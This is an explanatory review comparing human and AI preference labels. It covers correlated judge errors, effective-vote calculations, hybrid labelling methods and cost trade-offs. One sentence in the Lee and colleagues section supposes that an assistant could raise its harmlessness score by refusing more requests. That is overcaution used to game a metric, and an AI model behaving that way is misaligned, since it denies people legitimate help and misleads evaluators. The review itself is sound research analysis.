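Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran a more controlled experiment to test whether preference training makes AI judges share more errors. They trained three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on about 200 preference pairs each, using a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so this training didn't make their mistakes more alike.

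The experiment was small, and the direction of the change depended on which models the researchers included. The makers of the "untrained" models had already trained them to follow instructions, so the experiment compared some training with slightly more. Most importantly, it measured whether AI judges share errors with one another, not whether they acquire errors from people.

Researchers could directly test whether AI labellers learn a bias from human labels by starting with a model that has had no preference training. They could train one copy on ordinary human labels and another on labels with a known bias removed, such as a preference for longer responses. If only the first copy favoured longer responses as a judge, the labels would be the cause. Training a third copy on labels with the same bias exaggerated would show whether the effect grows with the bias.

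### How many votes is a panel worth?

Whatever their origin, shared errors make agreement among AI labellers weak evidence. Statisticians measure the loss by calculating how many independent judges a panel is worth, its number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The formula comes from the fact that averaging correlated votes removes less random variation than averaging independent ones. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 leave as much variation as two independent judges:

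9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99

Adding judges soon stops helping, because judges with correlation r can never count as more than 1/r independent judges. At a correlation of 0.44, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, from May 2026, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human labels. The study repeated the test on two similar datasets and on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench.

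A panel of nine AI judges was right on 72.0% of items in the main test, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the panel was right on about 94%. On the other three datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. All nine judges agreed on 319 items in the main test and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

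Other panels give similar results:

| Panel | Task | Correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*: nine judges | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The same nine judges | Preference pairs | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | Preference pairs | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Preference pairs | 0.56 | 1.4 |

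*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labels for e-commerce, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so mixing families helped somewhat. Mixing families didn't always help in the other studies. Among the nine judges, the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies.

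A panel can have many effective votes and still be inaccurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the majority vote of the ten open-weight judges was right on only 60% of the same 400 pairs, counting ties as wrong, while the majority vote of the three stronger models was right on 93%. The weaker judges made many unrelated mistakes, which made them less correlated but also made each vote less useful.

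The correlation also depends on the labels that define an error. If a reference label is wrong, all the judges that give the right answer are counted as wrong together. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently makes a mistake on 3.3% of pairs. Each judge would appear to be right 92% of the time, and the correlation between their apparent errors would be 0.56. These are the figures for the three stronger models, so wrong labels alone could produce them. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels for the open-weight panel, its correlation hardly changed, but those judges make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels matter much less. Someone would need to recheck the pairs that all three stronger models "got wrong" to find out whether the labels were wrong instead.

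Ambiguity could have the same effect in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, because the majority of 100 people isn't always right. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data where people disagreed most. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 independent votes, so ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation.

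In the same study, ten human raters would count as 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset, or about 3.9 to 5.5 for a panel of nine. But the study simulated these raters by drawing labels at random from the 100 that each item had received. This treats raters as interchangeable, so it can't detect groups who share a taste or misread the instructions in the same way. Part of the human raters' advantage may also come from careless mistakes, which are less correlated than errors of judgment. A direct measurement would follow individual raters across many items with verified answers.

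### Can a panel's behaviour reveal its mistakes?

A developer who uses AI labels also needs to know which individual verdicts to trust. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, the majority verdict of 5 to 17 judges differed from the reference label on 19% to 37% of items, depending on the benchmark. The rates were highest on LLMBar, which tests instruction following, and Chatbot Arena, where the reference label is a visitor's vote and may be wrong.

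The study gives each verdict a risk score without using correct answers. The score rises when the judges are uncertain, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' answers would predict, and when verdicts shift after the responses are swapped or the instructions are changed. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, all the judges chose the response that the visitor had rejected. The verdict would have seemed safe from a simple vote count, but swapping the responses had an unusually large effect, so the score flagged it for review.

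On Chatbot Arena, the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores had an error rate of 19.5%, compared with 34.3% for all verdicts. Averaging the judges' probabilities and keeping the most confident half gave 22.9%, so the more complex risk score is modestly better. The score can't detect a mistake that every judge makes confidently and repeats when the two responses are swapped, because such a verdict looks like a correct one.

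### How the two sources compare

| Weakness | Human raters | AI labellers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Often choose the longer answer | Some reward padding, current ones penalise it | Current AI labellers are probably better |
| Confident wording | Report fewer errors when the wording is confident | Not isolated in these tests | No comparison |
| Factual errors | Crowdworkers miss most of them | The best are right on about 96% of JudgeBench pairs | AI is probably better where answers are checkable |
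| Flattery | Mild preference, stronger in their own conversations | Often disagree with people about what is too flattering | AI may be worse at recognising it; no comparison of preference |
| Repeated items | Same choice 68% of the time in a small test | Same choice 91–98% of the time | AI is better |
| Reworded items | Some harm ratings change sharply | About 5% of verdicts change for typed decision models | Measures too different to compare |
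| Order of responses | Not isolated in these tests | Small effect in the best judges, large in others | No comparison |
| Own model family | Does not apply | Earlier studies found a preference | A fault of AI only |
| Shared errors | Ten raters count as 4.0–5.8 votes in a simulation | Nine judges count as 2.0–2.5 | AI is probably worse |

Most rows combine separate experiments, so they show the likely direction of a difference but not its size. Researchers could fill the row on confident wording fairly cheaply by giving AI labellers the same task as the crowdworkers in Park and colleagues' experiment. For flattery, they could show people and AI labellers the same pairs of answers, most differing only in praise, plus some in which the flattering answer is also wrong.

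## Which labels should come from people and which from AI?

Human raters and AI labellers have different weaknesses, so developers can use people for some labels and AI for others. But early research treated the two as alternatives, training one assistant on human labels and another on AI labels to see which assistant was better.

### Two assistants, two sources of labels

Lee and colleagues made this comparison in 2023. Every assistant started as the same kind of small PaLM 2 model, trained on example answers but not on preferences. This model was also the baseline. Three raters judged each set of responses. They ranked summaries and helpful replies from best to worst, and in a separate task marked each reply as harmless or harmful.

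| Result | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Reply judged harmless (baseline: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When raters compared the two trained assistants directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, so neither had a clear lead. Part of the gain over the baseline came from length, since the trained assistants' summaries averaged just over 160 characters and the baseline's 132. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates against the baseline on summaries fell to 61% for the assistant trained on human labels and 59% for the one trained on AI labels.

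All these results depend on raters, who can miss factual errors, so the tie is less informative than it looks. Suppose the assistant trained on human labels makes a factual error in 20% of its summaries and the one trained on AI labels makes one in 10%, but they are otherwise equally good. Raters who caught every error would prefer the second assistant 55% of the time. Raters who caught only one error in five, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, would prefer it 51% of the time, and even 2,000 comparisons would be too few to distinguish that from a tie.

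Lee and colleagues noticed summaries in which only the assistant trained on human labels had invented a plausible detail, such as the author's age. But annotators who compared 70 examples without knowing their source found no significant difference in accuracy. A sample that small would probably miss a gap of ten points.

The result for harmlessness is clearer, but a harmless reply can still be useless. Raters judged each reply separately, so an assistant could have raised its harmlessness score by refusing more requests.

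A reward model's agreement with human labels poorly predicted how good the assistant would be. Reward models trained on human labels matched new human labels more often than those trained on AI labels (79.3% against 74.2% for summaries and 76.0% against 67.8% for helpful dialogue), yet the resulting assistants tied. In another test, the researchers trained two assistants on AI labels generated with different instructions. Raters preferred one 59% of the time, although its reward model had matched human labels less often (74.2% against 77.9%). But its AI labels had matched human ones slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%). Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that AI labels closer to human ones may train better assistants, but they compared only two assistants.

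Combining human and AI labels brought no gain. An assistant trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But the researchers added AI labels to a full set of human ones, so the experiment didn't test how many human labels AI labels could replace.

### Saving human labels for likely mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to replace most of the human labels and spend the rest where the AI labeller was probably wrong. Their method works in a cycle:

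1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice. A label is more likely to be wrong if the reward model barely supports or contradicts it.
3. People label some of the doubtful pairs. The researchers simply reverse the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, which count several times each, and from the better-supported AI labels. Its scores determine which pairs people see next.

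On Anthropic's data, this raised agreement with held-out human labels from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%, using 6% of the human labels. On Reddit summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% of the labels. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised agreement much less, and repeating the cycle without any human labels barely raised it.

The figure for Anthropic's data is surprisingly high, given that Lee and colleagues' reward models, trained on the full set of human labels, matched only 76.0% of new labels for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. The labels in Xu and colleagues' test were probably more predictable than ordinary crowdworker labels, so the savings could be smaller on noisier data.

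The researchers also trained assistants on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with a baseline that had no preference training:

| Labels used for training | Wins on Anthropic's data | Wins on Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with people labelling doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

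Xu and colleagues think their method beat a full set of human labels because it left out noisy ones. That is plausible, but the assistants were compared by an AI judge, which may share GPT-4o's biases. Having people compare the same assistants would help show whether those biases affected the result.

The method's main weakness is that it looks for *inconsistent* AI labels. If GPT-4o always prefers a calm answer to an angry one, the reward model will learn this preference and strongly support the labels that follow it, so people will seldom see those pairs. The researchers do have people check some well-supported labels, but fewer than one in 1,000 of all pairs, which is fewer than 50 checks for a dataset of 50,000. A consistent mistake on 5% of the well-supported pairs would appear in two or three of those checks and would be easy to dismiss as ordinary disagreement.

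### When is another label worth buying?

A developer could instead have the AI labeller rate its confidence in each label and send the low-confidence pairs to experts. But its confidence may be low because it can't work out the answer or because people disagree, and another label helps much more in the first case.

Suppose an AI labeller predicts a 50–50 split on two pairs. The first pair contains two poems, and the labeller predicts with certainty that half of all readers prefer each one. The second contains two medical answers, and it predicts with certainty that all doctors would choose the same one, but not which. One doctor's label would settle the medical pair, while one reader's label would not change the labeller's prediction about the poems. The next label has one bit of uncertainty in both cases, so a developer who ranked pairs by total uncertainty would treat them alike.

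Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two parts by treating the AI's prediction as if it were a number of human labels. If a prediction of 80% for A is worth five labels, it counts as four votes for A and one for B. If five people then vote two to three, the new estimate is:

(4 + 2) / (5 + 5) = 60%

The more votes the estimate is based on, the less another label can change it. Lail calculates how much information one more label would provide for each pair and sends people the pairs where it would provide the most.

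Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 human labels for how the two sentences relate. The AI judge already had between zero and ten of those labels for each pair. When Lail bought labels for the top 10% of pairs, his method removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty did. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed almost as much error as his method (14.3 units compared with 15.0). The judge was about equally unfamiliar with every pair, so the label count was almost the only useful information.

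The ground truth was again the distribution of human labels, which is reasonable when the aim is to predict how people will answer. But comparing against those labels wouldn't reveal a mistake that most people make. The items also weren't preference pairs, so we don't know how well the method would work on those.

The judge's stated confidence was useless for choosing items. In a separate test with loaded dice, it reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die and 15 when it had a detailed description, although its predictions were far better with the description. A developer should check that stated confidence tracks real errors before using it to route labels.

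### Letting human labels guide AI labels

Human labels can also be more useful if AI labellers use them as examples. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale at Skywork AI in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, kept 26 million, and trained a family of reward models on those.

Unlike the leading laboratories, Skywork AI describes its division of work in detail:

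- **Language models** write a guideline for each pair, describing what a good answer needs and whether the choice is objective or controversial. They also label most of the pairs that need a new label.
- **Fewer than 20 trained annotators** make the final judgment on a much smaller set. They have to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They may consult chatbots but not leave the decision to them.
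- **Reward models** go through the remaining millions of pairs. They keep labels that they agree with and send many of the others to language models for a new verdict.

When an AI labeller judges a pair, it sees up to eight similar pairs that the annotators have already labelled. The researchers also look for pairs similar to those the reward model has got wrong, so that new labels go where the model is weakest.

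The company says fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. The real number may be much lower, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000. That would be less than half a percent of the pairs used for training.

Those labels seem to have mattered a great deal. In an early test, filtering the data with AI labels alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the score was 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it. The gains also appeared on JudgeBench, where the right answers are verified, so they don't just come from imitating raters more closely. The new eight-billion-parameter reward model scored 80.0% there, compared with 62.9% for the company's earlier model of the same size.

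But the human labels helped mainly when annotators had time and tools to check the answers. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of working, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 0.4 points |
| The AI-written guideline as well | 1.1 points |
| Search engines, chatbots and the full checking rules as well | 3.2 points |

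Annotators labelled a different set of pairs each time, and reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The choice of pairs could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain from ordinary human labels, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to explain that way.

These carefully checked labels are good training material but a poor independent test of AI labellers, because annotators could consult language models and worked from guidelines that language models had written. This affects one of the paper's own comparisons. The researchers relabelled the verified pairs by other methods and measured agreement with the original labels:

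| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI and people together | 87% | 77% |
| AI and people together, with similar examples | 93% | 84% |

The combined methods resemble the process that produced the original labels, so they were likely to match those labels best. Comparing people alone with AI alone is fairer. People did better on both kinds of pair, and their lead was more than twice as large on subjective pairs.

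The AI results may already be out of date. The researchers suggest that their AI labellers were too weak, and they couldn't afford to run the strongest models on all the data. Newer models do far better on JudgeBench than most of those available in early 2025. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with current AI labellers to find out how much of the human contribution they could replace.

### Keeping the reasons as well as the choice

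In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave an AI labeller people's reasons too. They studied assistants that send messages on a user's behalf after reading the user's emails, calendar and documents. These messages may reveal something private or leave out something the recipient needs. In total, 599 people compared 1,350 pairs of messages, marked leaks and omissions, and explained their choices.

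The researchers then asked four AI judges to assess new messages for the same situations. With the human annotations, the judges' average agreement with each other rose from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions.

This increase alone doesn't show that the judges became more accurate, because four judges who read the same annotations will repeat the same mistakes in them. To check accuracy, the researchers carefully labelled 30 pairs themselves. On leaks, the AI judges' average agreement with these labels was 0.45 without annotations and 0.54 with annotations for the *other* message in the pair. The original annotators' majority vote scored 0.62. The annotations seem to help, but the test is small and again treats human labels as the truth.

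Tamber and colleagues also used the annotations to train small assistants. They counted a message as clean if it neither leaked private information nor left out anything important, according to two AI judges that had seen the human annotations:

| Training | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 19.1% | 13.3% |
| Automatic search for forbidden and required phrases | 21.9% | 25.7% |
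| Reward model trained on human choices and leak labels | 26.1% | 18.4% |
| AI labeller that reads the human annotations | 32.6% | 28.1% |

The AI labeller with the full annotations did best, probably in part because those annotations included what people thought an assistant should mention. The reward model had learned nothing about omissions, and assistants trained with it left out more. But the AI judges that compared the results were given the same kind of annotations as the winning labeller, which may have biased them in its favour. The phrase search also used a different training dataset.

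The researchers chose pairs in which three AI judges had unanimously found a leak in at least one message, so the data probably contains few of the leaks that AI judges tend to overlook. Human labels would be most valuable for those leaks.

### Where people have the better claim

Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgment helps define what counts as a privacy violation. Suppose an assistant moves a meeting because its user has a hospital appointment. Whether it may tell a colleague the reason depends on what the user and people like them consider acceptable. An AI labeller can predict their answer, perhaps very well, but the prediction is right only if it matches what they think.

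The same is true of taste, as with the two poems, and of many questions of value. Local knowledge and personal needs are further reasons to use human labels, because they may appear nowhere in the text that an AI labeller sees. For example, a Malaysian reader may know why an answer would offend people in one part of the country, and a user may want a short answer because they are reading on a train.

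An AI labeller could predict the average reader's preferences better than any single rater does, since one person's taste may be unusual. This is a good reason to use AI predictions once a developer has checked them against enough people. The developer still needs to keep asking people, because tastes and norms change, and a developer who collects only predictions can't tell when they go wrong.

The argument also depends on asking the right people. Workers on Prolific can say what they would find acceptable, but they can't speak for the person whose medical history an assistant reveals. A label also doesn't express a rater's own view if the rater must apply someone else's standard. Skywork AI's annotators followed AI-written guidelines even on subjective pairs, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture minority preferences.

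### Where AI has the better claim

When a question has a right answer, a label is valuable only if it is correct, whoever gives it. Many such questions are too hard for most raters. A crowdworker may not be able to follow a mathematical proof, and even a good programmer may need half an hour to find a mistake in unfamiliar code. An AI labeller can read a long answer in seconds, and the best ones make few mistakes on JudgeBench.

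Liu and colleagues found language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code. They also say that more than 90% of their objective pairs involved fact-checking, mathematics, code or specialist knowledge, and that models with search tools could handle these faster and usually more cheaply than people. They base this judgment on experience, but in their own data AI alone matched the verified labels on only 75% of objective pairs. That figure covers several models of different strengths, however, and some of them couldn't search the web.

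AI labels are also cheaper, which makes it affordable to cover rare topics, especially when the human labeler would be a doctor or a lawyer.

Some tasks need neither human nor AI labels. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. These checks are cheap and don't reward confident wording, but they cover only what someone thought to test. In *PrivacyAlign*, for example, training with the phrase search reduced Nemotron's leaks from 56.1% of messages to 38.3%, but omissions rose from 53.4% to 61.5%.

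The case for AI labels is weaker when mistakes are serious and hard to verify. Lee and colleagues, whose results favour AI labels overall, recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

### What the same money buys

Suppose a careful expert label costs $5, a crowdworker's label $1 and an AI label five cents. Then $5 buys one expert label, five crowd labels or 100 AI labels. These prices are invented, though Liu and colleagues also use five cents for an AI label in their budget example.

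Suppose also that the pair has a right answer, which an expert finds 90% of the time, a crowdworker 80% and the AI labeller 85%. If the developer spends the whole $5 on one pair and takes the majority verdict, the chance of a correct label depends on how the mistakes are related:

| Mistakes | One expert | Five crowdworkers | 100 AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 94% | Over 99% |
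| Identical within each source | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| A falsehood that fools each crowdworker and AI label 70% of the time, independently | 90% | 16% | Under 1% |

Crowd labels are worth buying in the first row, where people make random mistakes. The first-row figure for AI is unrealistic, because a current AI labeller nearly always repeats its verdict and different models share many mistakes. AI labelling is closer to the second row, so buying 100 AI labels for one pair wastes most of the money. The expert is the best choice in the third row, if they actually check the claim.

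*ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset that could help replace these invented accuracies with real ones. For each pair, it contains labels from two crowdworkers and two people with a relevant graduate degree. Its official labels come from an equally weighted majority vote, so they can't show what the experts add. Researchers could measure that by verifying the answers to some of the factual questions and comparing how often each group was right.

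A developer who is training a reward model will usually spread the money over many pairs. With $5,000, it can label 1,000 pairs with experts, 5,000 with crowdworkers or 100,000 with AI. If mistakes are random, a rough measure of how much the labels teach is:

equivalent number of perfect labels = N × (2p − 1)²

Here N is the number of labels and p is the chance that each is right. Wrong labels cancel out some of the right ones, so labels that are right only half the time provide no information. By this measure, the expert labels are worth 640 perfect ones, the crowd labels 1,800 and the AI labels 49,000. The AI labels are by far the best purchase if the AI's mistakes are random.

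The formula fails when mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose 5% of the pairs concern drug doses and the AI labeller gets all of them wrong. The 100,000 AI labels then include 5,000 that train a model to make the same mistake, and buying more AI labels would make the problem worse. Spending the whole budget on experts would avoid this problem but would provide only 50 labels on doses.

Buying both kinds of label works better. The developer could spend $3,500 on 70,000 AI labels and $1,000 on having experts check 200 random pairs. About ten of those pairs would concern drug doses, and the experts would disagree with the AI labeller on about nine of them. They would also disagree on about 35 of the other pairs, partly because of the experts' own mistakes, so someone would have to read all 44 disagreements to notice the problem with doses. The last $500 would buy 100 expert labels on doses, which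 the developer could use as examples for the AI labeller and to test whether it improves. If it doesn't, the developer could remove the 3,500 AI labels on doses.

Questions of taste are different because there is no right answer for an expert to find. If 70% of readers prefer one poem to another, the developer needs about 100 readers to estimate that share to within nine percentage points. An AI prediction can reduce the number of readers needed somewhat. In Lail's test, one prediction was worth about five human labels, which is good value for a few cents. But 100 predictions from the same model would still be worth about five labels, so the developer should spend the rest of the money on readers.
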